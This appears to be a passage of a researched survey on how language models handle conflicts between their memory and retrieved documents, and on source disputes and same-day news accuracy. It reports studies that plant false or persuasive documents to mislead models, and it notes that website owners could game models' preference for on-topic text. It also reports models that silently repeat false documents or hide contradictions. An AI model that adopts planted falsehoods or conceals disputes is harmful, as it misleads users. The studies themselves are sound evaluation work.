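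Google has four FACTS benchmarks. Kaggle, which Google owns, runs them for all developers and averages the four scores. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the memory benchmark uses questions that interest many users and whose answers appear in Wikipedia. It therefore tests whether a model can recall what it has probably read more than whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information. Some developers have begun to subtract points for their own models' errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, uses a net score that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one.

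All these tests use short questions, and a model that passes them can still fail in a longer answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions singly and as parts of a longer request. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also varied with a fact's position in the answer, and one error made another more likely. In longer answers, each claim needs to be checked, as the section on fact-checking describes.

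### Does the floor remain once a model can search?

The floor mostly doesn't apply to published facts when a model can look them up. It concerns what a model can learn from its training text, and a retrieved page can supply a birthday that the text never mentioned. OpenAI reports that some models come close to 100% on SimpleQA, presumably with web access, since the four models in the Nature article scored far below that from memory.

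But search can't find a birthday that nobody has put online, and ordinary marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Chatbots refused less often once they could search, as the audits of planted false stories in a later section show, and some of the answers they gave instead were false.

How well a model can identify what it doesn't know also affects whether it searches. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models with modest knowledge but few hallucinations may suit systems with search tools, because good calibration helps them choose which questions to look up.

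## One wrong document against the model's memory

A search can correct a model's outdated memory, but it can also put a false page into the context. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models respond when a single document contradicts the answer they would have given without it. It used over 1,200 questions that GPT-4o wrote from source pages in six domains: drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and years, names and places from Wikipedia.

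The researchers put each question to six models twice. The first time, the models had only the question, so they answered from memory. The second time, they also had an extract from the source page and a standard instruction to use it. The extract was accurate in some runs, but in others the researchers had changed the answer in it, with changes ranging from slight to absurd. They multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10 and moved years by up to a century. A name like Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

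### The two errors

Write r(q) for a model's answer to question q from memory, and r(q|c) for its answer once document c is in the context. Wu and colleagues define two error rates:

context bias = P( r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is wrong and r(q) is right )

prior bias = P( r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is right and r(q) is wrong ).

A model shows context bias when it gives a wrong document's answer even though its memory was right, and prior bias when it sticks with a wrong answer from memory even though the document was right. The table gives both as percentages but leaves out answers that matched neither source. Those made up 6.5% of GPT-4o's replies when its memory was right and the document was wrong.

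| Model | Right memory dropped for a wrong document | Wrong memory kept against a right document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 5.7 |

The paper's summary gives the rate of the first error as "over 60%", which is true of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 but not of the other four models. Newer models have since replaced all six, so these scores are out of date. The test also contained far more wrong documents than an ordinary search returns, so even in 2024 the scores didn't show how often users received wrong answers.

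Trusting the document was a sensible default, since GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly from memory and 97.1% with an accurate article. Prior bias was rare here, though models sometimes override correct news pages, as a later section on same-day news describes.

Across the test, models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the truth. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, and adopted the document's value when it was 30 or 45 mg. Memory therefore gave some protection against absurd values but much less against a dose 50% too high, which a reader is also less likely to notice.

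Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their initial answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer from memory. Each 10-percentage-point rise in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the domain. Even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower that chance by only 45 points.

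### Why reducing one error tends to raise the other

A test needs both right and wrong documents. If all of them were wrong, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them, and if all were right, it could do well by accepting every document. A useful model has to distinguish right documents from wrong ones, and its confidence is an imperfect guide to which are which.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. For 100 of them its memory is right and the document is wrong, and for the other 100 the reverse is true. The model follows the document unless its confidence in its memory exceeds some threshold. All the counts in this example are invented.

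| Rule | Right memories dropped | Wrong memories kept | Right answers out of 200 | Right answers if only 20 of the 200 documents are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | 100 | 0 | 100 | 180 |
| Keep memory above 90% confidence | 60 | 5 | 135 | 179 |
| Keep memory above 50% confidence | 25 | 25 | 150 | 150 |
| Always keep memory | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

Lowering the threshold lets a model keep more correct memories, but also more wrong ones, because models are sometimes confident and wrong. The best threshold also depends on how often documents are wrong. With equal numbers of each case, the 50% rule does best. If only one document in ten is wrong and the error rates within each group stay the same, believing every document does slightly better than any other rule in the table. A developer who tunes a model on a test full of false documents could therefore make it worse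 at answering from accurate ones.

The trade-off applies to a single model with a fixed ability to judge its own memory. Claude Opus abandoned correct memories about half as often as GPT-4o and kept wrong ones at almost the same rate, so a better model can reduce one error with little change in the other.

Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the model's judgement without retraining it. They ran the model with and without the document, computed the average token probability of each answer, and kept the answer with the higher average. Comparing raw probabilities favours the document, because answers given with the document mostly have probabilities near the top of the range, while the probabilities of answers from memory are spread almost evenly from low to high.

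A second version therefore compares percentiles. Suppose the answer from memory has a probability of 0.85, higher than 80% of the model's answers from memory, and the answer from the document has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 30% of its answers from documents. The second version chooses the answer from memory because its percentile is higher, even though the document's answer has the higher raw probability.

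For GPT-4o, the percentile version raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut context bias from 30.4% to 10.7%, but it raised prior bias from 2.1% to 8.5%. (The starting rates are half of those in the first table, apparently because the denominator here includes both kinds of case.) Restoring answers from memory at random until prior bias reached the same 8.5% gave an accuracy of only 57.5%, so the probabilities do contain information about which source is right.

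The method works only with models that expose their token probabilities. It could also cause a model that is confident in an outdated name, such as Adler, to reject the news report that names Benson.

### How the document is written

Earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage and found that models strongly tended to answer from memory. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, found that models sometimes answered from the context and sometimes from memory. According to later papers that build on it, models usually gave the false answer when shown a single coherent passage arguing for it, and answered from memory when the context also contained evidence for the remembered answer.

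Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, offers a plausible explanation for the gap. Swapping one name in a passage leaves the rest describing the original person, so the text is no longer consistent, whereas a passage written from scratch can be consistent with its false claim throughout.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found broader evidence for the effect of coherence in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 open models false statements about capital cities, authors, company founders and similar facts. When they replaced one false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, every model became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Larger models relied more on memory overall, though the effect of size varied between model families.

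The wording of the question could matter even more. In one model, Qwen3-14B, changing a plain question about a capital into a sentence beginning "Of course" shifted its reliance on memory by up to 95 points. A context bias of 60% or 30% therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt. Wu and colleagues found a smaller effect in GPT-4, which followed documents less often when prompted to use reasonable judgement.

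### Memory and context inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, most of which contain several attention heads. At each position, an attention head computes how relevant each earlier token is and brings information from the most relevant ones to that position, where that information influences the next word.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), by Jin, Cao and colleagues, described some attention heads as memory heads, which promote the answer from training, and others as context heads, which promote the answer in the document. If the division were clean, an engineer could switch off the memory heads to make the model rely on the document, or the context heads to make it rely on its training. The paper reported that switching off heads this way produced large shifts in both directions.

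In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that the roles of attention heads change with the input. They switched off one head at a time in Gemma-2b, a small open model, and measured how this changed the probabilities of a country's true capital and a false one given in the context. When the context held a single false sentence, switching off any of the four most influential heads made the false answer 11 to 18 percentage points more likely, so these heads had been supporting the model's memory.

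The researchers then replaced the sentence with a coherent false paragraph. Switching off one of the four heads now made the false answer 17 points less likely, and switching off another made it 13 points less likely. In both cases the true answer became more likely. The same heads that had favored the model's memory over a bare sentence therefore favored the document when it was persuasive. Li and colleagues call this mixture superposition and suggest that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

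Superposition also makes repairs hard to combine. With the coherent paragraph in the context, the unmodified model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Their own method, JuICE, uses only attention heads whose effect stays consistent across several kinds of conflict. It runs the model once and saves those heads' outputs, then runs it again with scaled copies of the outputs added. This could almost completely reverse the model's preference for the document, even when the document was a coherent paragraph. The experiments used six small open models, and the method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so the results show what is possible more than what commercial chatbots do.

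Engineers can also change how the model chooses each word. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that compare the next-word probabilities with and without the document, then exaggerate the difference. This pushes the answer towards the document, whether or not the document is correct.

### Which source should win?

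With any of these controls, someone still has to decide whether the model should favor the document or its memory, and the right choice depends on the request. For example, a summary of the old travel guide should name Adler, but an answer about who is prime minister should name Benson.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the facts the same and changed the task. They identified claims that each model maintained across several wordings of a question, then supplied passages that agreed with the claim or contradicted it, either plausibly or absurdly. For example, if a model's answer was that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might give the pull of Mars's gravity as the cause, and an absurd one might give a dance party.

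Contradictions between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. When the models had to answer using only the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2, the strongest of them, lost about 31 points when the contradiction was absurd. When told to use only its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contained an absurd contradiction, and 33.7% if it contained a plausible one.

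GPT-5.2 thus made both kinds of error, following the document when told to use its memory and using its memory when told to follow the document. For the 33.7% figure, Sun and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model departed from its own earlier view after being told to keep to it, so the figure doesn't measure whether the answers were true. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible, because the plausible alternatives came from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer.

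Repeating a passage or adding an explanation to it made models rely on it more. The explanation improved performance when the task was to follow the passage but hurt it when the task was to use memory, which is another form of the trade-off in ClashEval.

Conflicts can also distort test results, because language models grade many of the tests, including SimpleQA. In one example, a passage recommended motor oil and sandpaper for toothache. The question was whether a person can treat toothache at home, and the answer key was "Yes". A model answered yes and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o, acting as grader, marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was to compare the answer with the key. On 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less closely than the humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

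### Tests on newer models

In a simple test of 2026 models, Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works such as films. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In a smaller run of 100 questions, the rates dropped to 7.6%, 6.1% and 11.8% when the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge.

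The three models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence, so in many cases there was no correct memory for it to override. Those first figures therefore don't show that newer models are more easily misled than GPT-4o. The work is also a single author's preprint, and its reference list misattributes *Taming Knowledge Conflicts*. The effect of the instruction is too large to dismiss, but GPT-5.2's score of 33.7% suggests that an instruction to use memory works less well against a full, plausible passage than against one bare sentence.

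*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used only questions that all five of its models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help, to avoid testing them on facts they had not learned. This left 86 questions in health, psychology and economics. A language model that was not told which option was correct then wrote a confident case for a wrong one. The five models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

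In a multiple-choice test with these documents, the models as a group usually chose the document's wrong answer, even though the right one was in their memory. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory most often. All the models followed false claims less often on FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are obviously absurd.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models mentioned the contradiction, since a user who is told about it can investigate. Only about a third of the replies did. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat programs often hide, than in their replies.

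The researchers then embedded the false documents in ordinary requests for help. One document concerned a man with a stab wound and blood pressing on his heart. The correct step is to drain the sac around the heart, but the document recommended draining the chest cavity. In one version, the user wanted to add the text to personal study notes, and in another, to a hospital's emergency protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often when the stakes were high. GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than the other models. The remaining three models complied at about the same rate regardless of the stakes.

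Plausibility had the same effect here as in ClashEval two years earlier. The models flagged the least plausible documents in almost all replies, but the most plausible ones in only about a quarter. The models rated plausibility themselves, so a doctor or economist might rank the documents differently. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), by Wan, Wu and colleagues, reports a similar result. Seven models, including GPT-5, were good at recognising false claims presented alone, but deliberately refined false evidence reduced their accuracy by 43.8% to 82.5% relative to its original level.

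Warning the user also has a drawback, because the models occasionally reported a conflict when Luo and colleagues gave them accurate documents for comparison. The models in this experiment had only one document to work from. A chatbot with web search could look for a second source, although that source might contradict the first.

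## Several documents that disagree with each other

A web search usually puts several pages into the context, and some of them may contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 25% of unambiguous questions brought up contradictory pages. A model that always reported both sides would handle some of these conflicts well, but in others it would give an outdated figure or a false report the same weight as the truth.

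How a model should respond depends on why the documents disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides source conflicts into four types and proposes a different kind of answer for each.

| Type | Question | What the pages contain | Answer it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary answers | Who has the biggest airport? | King Fahd in Saudi Arabia has the largest area; Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta has the most passengers | Give both and explain the measures, without presenting a dispute |
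| Differing opinions or research results | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Some pages report benefits; another advises people with diabetes against it | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 or 38, depending on the page's date | Give the latest figure; mentioning older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017 on one page; 30 May, the date of the last episode, on another | Give the correct date and ignore the wrong one |

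The last column gives the researchers' view of how a person would normally respond. To separate the first two types, they ask whether one person could accept all the answers at once. Someone can believe that one airport is the largest and another the busiest, but not that fasting both helps and harms the same patient. Some contradictions also disappear when the model has more of the text. Search snippets gave several dates for Toyota's beginnings, including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events.

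The CONFLICTS benchmark has 458 questions from earlier collections, including FreshQA, with about nine search results each. Two annotators labelled each question independently and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary answers in 115, differing opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. The researchers picked questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't represent ordinary searches. Five cases are also too few to show how well models reject misinformation.

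With a plain prompt, the six models and settings tested responded as expected 59.4% to 68.3% of the time. When a question had a single right answer, about nine in ten replies included it. A reply could still fail, for example by giving both the right and the wrong date for *Prison Break*. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, responded as expected. In the middle column, the model first had to identify the type of conflict, and in the last column, the researchers told it the type.

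| Type | Plain prompt | Model identifies the type | Researchers give the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Differing opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Identifying the type of conflict doubled the score on disputed questions but lowered it slightly when the pages agreed. The researchers read a sample of the failures and found that the model gave only one view or strongly favoured one on disputed questions, but often hedged when the pages agreed or some were merely old. Telling the model to hedge more would therefore fix some answers but make others worse. The model that was best at identifying the type was right only 65.3% of the time.

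Newer models have replaced all of these. A Gemini model also graded the answers, including those from other Gemini models, though its grades matched human grades in 89 of 100 sampled cases.

### Three copies of one wrong report

If a page is outdated or false, the model has to choose between the pages, and simple rules for choosing can give different answers. Suppose someone asks in mid-June who the prime minister of country X is. Benson replaced Adler in March and still holds the office. The model's search returns five documents.

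| Document | Date shown | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| News site's false report that Benson has resigned | 10 June | Costa |
| Copy on a second site | 11 June | Costa |
| Copy on a third site | 12 June | Costa |
| Old travel guide whose website updates the date automatically | 14 June | Adler |
| Parliament's list of ministers | 20 March | Benson |

For source-weighting, give the official list a weight of 5, each news site 2 and the travel guide 1. (These weights are invented.)

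| Rule | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Costa 3, Adler 1, Benson 1 | Costa |
| Newest wins | 14 June is the latest date | Adler |
| Source-weighting, counting every document | Costa 6, Benson 5, Adler 1 | Costa |
| Source-weighting, counting copies once | Benson 5, Costa 2, Adler 1 | Benson |

Weighting the sources helps here only if the system also recognises which ones are copies. If the second and third sites copy everything on the first without checking, they will repeat its claim about Benson's resignation whether or not it is true, so their copies add no evidence.

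The last rule also gets the right name partly by luck. If Benson had resigned on 10 June, a list from March couldn't show it, and the same weights would return the wrong name. A careful system would search for official confirmation. If it found none, it could answer that parliament's list names Benson, but that a single unconfirmed report, repeated on two other sites, names Costa as her replacement.

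### What sways a model

A language model doesn't apply any of these rules explicitly. Researchers find out what influences it by changing one feature of the documents at a time. Wan, Wallace and Klein did this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), using models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2. They collected contentious yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and web pages supporting each answer.

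A model received two paragraphs, one arguing for "yes" and one for "no" on the same question, in both orders, and had to choose an answer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. Another language model then edited the "yes" paragraphs. Compared with only adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. In every model except GPT-4, a paragraph's similarity to the question also predicted whether it won.

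A website owner could exploit this preference without improving the evidence on the page. But the paragraphs had no web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment couldn't show whether models are influenced by who published something or when.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the publisher on 13 open models. They gave each model two tables about the same invented person, building or event, identical except for one value, and asked for that value. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured

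source preference = P(answer A, with the sources named) − P(answer A, without them).

Because the facts were invented and equally plausible, the models couldn't use memory to choose between them. Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually picked one of the two values, although nothing in the tables showed which was right.

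A publication date alone can change how a model ranks a passage. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, a 2025 study, added invented publication dates to passages without changing their text. All seven models tested then ranked passages with newer dates higher. With Llama 3 8B, the dates reversed more than a quarter of the choices between two passages. This effect would raise the ranking of the travel guide in the example, even though nobody had revised its text.

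Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could make models prefer it to a claim from a more credible one. Their fine-tuning method reduced this effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared repetition with independent support. Four models first answered contentious questions from memory, then read documents that all opposed their answer. Separate documents changed 63% to 68% of the answers, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77%. When answers changed, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 separate documents or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. Paraphrases therefore took more repetition to work, but they eventually changed more answers than they should have, given that they added no new evidence. Asking a model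 which document mattered most isn't a reliable way to detect this problem, because Llama 3.1 70B identified the document with the largest measured effect on only 26% of questions.

Models differ in how they respond to repetition. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, a 2026 simulation, exposed four small models to repeated statements in a social media feed. Gemma 3 4B then rated the repeated statements as truer, but GPT-5-nano was mildly sceptical of them. Most of the evidence on repetition and source preference comes from open models, so it's a weak guide to how the leading commercial systems would treat the three copies.

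### Giving each document its own reader

A system can also examine the documents separately before combining them. To test this, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built RAMDocs, a benchmark of 500 ambiguous questions with documents that mix valid alternatives, falsehoods and irrelevant pages. For a question about when Michael Jordan was born, one document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for the professor of the same name, and a third gives the false date 1998. A response is scored as correct only if it includes every valid answer, in this case both 1963 and 1956, and no false one. Questions have an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each.

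Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the same language model, called an agent. Each agent answers from its own document. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The agents read the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The agent with the professor's document can therefore keep answering 1956 even if most of the other documents are about the basketball player. With five documents and three rounds, the method makes up to 18 calls to the model instead of one.

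The gain on RAMDocs was small for that much computation. Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6% when it read all the documents together and 34.4% with MADAM-RAG. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 20.6% to 26.4%, and GPT-4o-mini from 25.0% to 28.0%. MADAM-RAG helped more on a set of FaithEval questions with one right answer and some altered documents, where Llama rose from 27.3% to 43.1%.

The researchers also took questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents supporting a false answer. The plain method's score dropped by 46% as the number of false documents grew. MADAM-RAG did better with each number of false documents, but its score also declined. Giving each document its own agent can keep a lone document from being overlooked, but three copies of a false report would still get three agents.

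Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *X-MADAM-RAG*, adapted the method to disagreements between Chinese and English documents and openly reported a weakness in their own test. Their system scored 96.7% on 300 examples, but a simple program that looked for fixed phrases such as "the answer is", without using a language model, scored 100%. When the researchers rewrote the documents to remove these phrases and tested 100 examples, the simple program scored zero and X-MADAM-RAG scored 30%, while the same model reading all the documents together scored 65%.

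When the researchers supplied the correct answer from each document, the rest of their system worked perfectly, even on the rewritten text. The system was therefore failing to read individual documents correctly, and debate or voting can't help until that step works. They tested only one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and a stronger one might read the rewritten documents much better.

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) instead converts disagreement into a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one document puts 0.8 of its support on Adler and another puts 0.8 on Benson, each leaving 0.2 undecided. The two claims can't both be true, so the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An older rule for combining evidence discards this amount and rescales the rest, giving each name 0.44 and leaving 0.11 undecided. At its most cautious setting, the paper's rule adds the conflict to the undecided part, which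 becomes 0.68, with 0.16 for each name. The system then answers, explains the disagreement or abstains, depending on the uncertainty.

The researchers estimate that this reduced the hallucination rate on a set of ambiguous questions to 34.8%, from 45.3% with an earlier corrective method. But the system counts differently worded statements of the same answer as additional support, so it too could treat copies as independent evidence.

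### Answers that hide a dispute

An answer can be faithful to one document without mentioning that another contradicts it. Cattan and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark for this problem, WikiContradict (Hou et al., 2024), whose questions come from pairs of passages in Wikipedia articles tagged as containing contradictions. According to Liu and colleagues, Hou's team found that the best models of the time often ignored the contradictions and answered with too much confidence.

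ConflictScore measures how much of an answer is in dispute. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, statements small enough to judge separately, which the section on fact-checking explains. It then decides whether each document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. The first score is

share of disputed claims = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document / all claims.

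If four of six claims are disputed, the score is 0.67. The second score averages the following ratio over all claims:

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

Lower is better for both scores. An answer scores better if it acknowledges a dispute, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it. Pages on both sides can therefore count as supporting a sentence that recommends vaccination but mentions exceptions for severe allergies.

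Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting documents on 100 topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. The share of claims that were disputed was 51% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Telling the models to be cautious and consider all perspectives lowered these figures by only one to two points. Detailed rules on hedging and attribution did no better overall, and raised Qwen3's figure to 56%.

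These figures probably overstate the problem. If a report attributes one finding to study A and the opposite finding to study B, the method may split them into two disputed claims, even though a reader would see both sides. The method also treats all documents as equally reliable. In the example of country X, three documents support the false claim that Costa is prime minister and two contradict it, a ratio of 0.4. The true claim about Benson scores worse, at 0.8, because one document supports it and four contradict it.

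*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a rubric for scoring the answer as a whole. Under this rubric, a system misses a conflict if it blends contradictory sources into one unqualified conclusion, but differences in detail don't count as conflicts. The system gets credit for noting a conflict in either its answer or the model's reasoning, even though that reasoning is often hidden.

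Knowing about a conflict can help a model correct itself. Liu and colleagues had four models answer questions about common misconceptions using search results, check those answers for conflicts and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 81–85% to 83–89%, a slightly larger gain than from a general instruction to weigh the evidence. But one model, which had correctly answered that it is legal to chew gum in Singapore but illegal to import or sell it, changed its answer after noticing that several apparently authoritative pages contradicted it.

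Sometimes the documents don't support any answer. In the 2026 revision of *From Evidence to Judgment* (first released in December 2025), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues trained four open models to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and then write a cited answer or refuse. Refusing was the right response to 128 of the 736 test questions. The models scored at most 0.43 before training and at least 0.83 afterwards on a 0-to-1 scale that penalises both missed and unnecessary refusals.

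The training didn't consistently help models choose the right answer when there was one. Each trained model answered the same questions under three different prompts, and it was right more often than its untrained version in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. Models trained on the same examples without the written judgements did worse with a short prompt, so the judgements seem to have helped. The language models that graded whether an answer suited the type of conflict agreed only moderately with people, which makes this harder to measure.

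### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published norms that reject automatic balance. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, models should describe significant views fairly but give each one attention in proportion to its support. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, speak plainly where the evidence is clear, be sceptical of unreliable websites, and follow good evidence even against the position of an official body. A model that simply ranked government sources first, as most of those in *Whose Facts Win?* did, would fall short of that last expectation.

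The question about fasting and diabetes is a hard case for these norms. Cattan and colleagues print extracts from three pages. One reports that a few small human studies found weight loss and a reduced need for insulin, another describes intermittent fasting as an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, and the third advises against the diet for people with diabetes in general. It would be a mistake to settle the question by counting pages, which favour fasting two to one. A neutral summary avoids that mistake, but it hides how small the studies were if it gives each side equal space.

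To describe each view in proportion to its support, the model has to judge the studies, and the experiments above give little reason to assume it will do this well. The pages also differ in which patients they cover. Fasting could help many people with type 2 diabetes and still be dangerous for someone who injects insulin, since fasting without adjusting the dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The pages are therefore partly complementary, and a good answer would separate the groups of patients before describing what remains in dispute. It would put the warning about insulin first, even if only one page mentioned it, because the person asking might act on the answer that day.

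## Same-day news questions put to six commercial chatbots

Suzgun and colleagues asked six commercial chatbots about events that had been in the news for only a few hours, and let them search the live web for answers. In most experiments on conflicting documents, researchers choose or write what the model reads.

Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC News services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles aren't translations of a single English feed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, in the language of the articles, for a total of 2,100. Each question was about one detail, such as the host city of the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia, or the time and place of a Lamborghini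 crash in Kanpur. The four wrong options were close to the right answer, such as a slightly different number or a statement credited to the wrong person.

All six models answered each day's questions at the same time, with their makers' own web search switched on, giving 12,600 answers in total. Each question began with the date, so a model could not deny recent events simply because it didn't know the date. The researchers wanted to test the products people use, but they sent the questions through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), and the apps may answer differently. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2 two months earlier, so GPT-5's scores are a poor guide to what ChatGPT users were getting in February.

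### Scores with and without answer options

The chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly overall. The table gives each model's percentage score for the 14 days, followed by its percentage scores on a later one-day test in which the researchers asked the same questions with and without the answer options. The one-day figures come from a web page about the project, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues.

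| Model | 14 days, with options | 6 April, with options | 6 April, without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 92.7 | 78.0–78.7 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 78.7–79.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 97 | 82–86 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 93.3 | 75.3–76.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 81.3 | 64.7–66.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 69.3 | 45.3–47.3 |

Over the 14 days, Gemini 3 Flash got about one answer in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. The researchers included GPT-4o mini as an older, smaller model for comparison. They didn't test people using a search engine on the same questions, so the scores can't show whether the chatbots are better or worse than a person looking up the news.

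These scores are high by the standards of earlier tests. RealTimeQA, which Kasai and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes its questions from weekly quizzes on English-language news sites such as CNN. According to Suzgun and colleagues, the best systems with retrieval scored about 60% at its launch and in the low 80s by 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA* page now lists the benchmark as saturated, which normally means that the best models' scores are too close to the maximum to separate them. RealTimeQA is only loosely comparable with the BBC questions, because those were in six languages and asked about the same day's news.

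Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also scored highest, 0.6 percentage points ahead of Grok 4. The researchers estimate that writing the questions gave it an advantage of at most about one point, which could account for its lead.

Answer options help a model that has found only part of the story, because it can rule some of them out. On the questions of 6 April, average accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. The graders accepted paraphrases but marked replies such as "I could not find this" as wrong. Some of the roughly 30% marked wrong were therefore abstentions, which harm a reader less than false answers, but the published scores don't separate the two.

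In the researchers' own figures, Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped from second place to fourth when the options were removed, although they report that the ranking of the models didn't change. The gap between Claude and Grok 4 in the last column is three points, about four questions out of 150, which could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro's lead on that day is also doubtful. Because some of its data was missing, the researchers scored it on only 100 questions in four languages, none of them Hindi.

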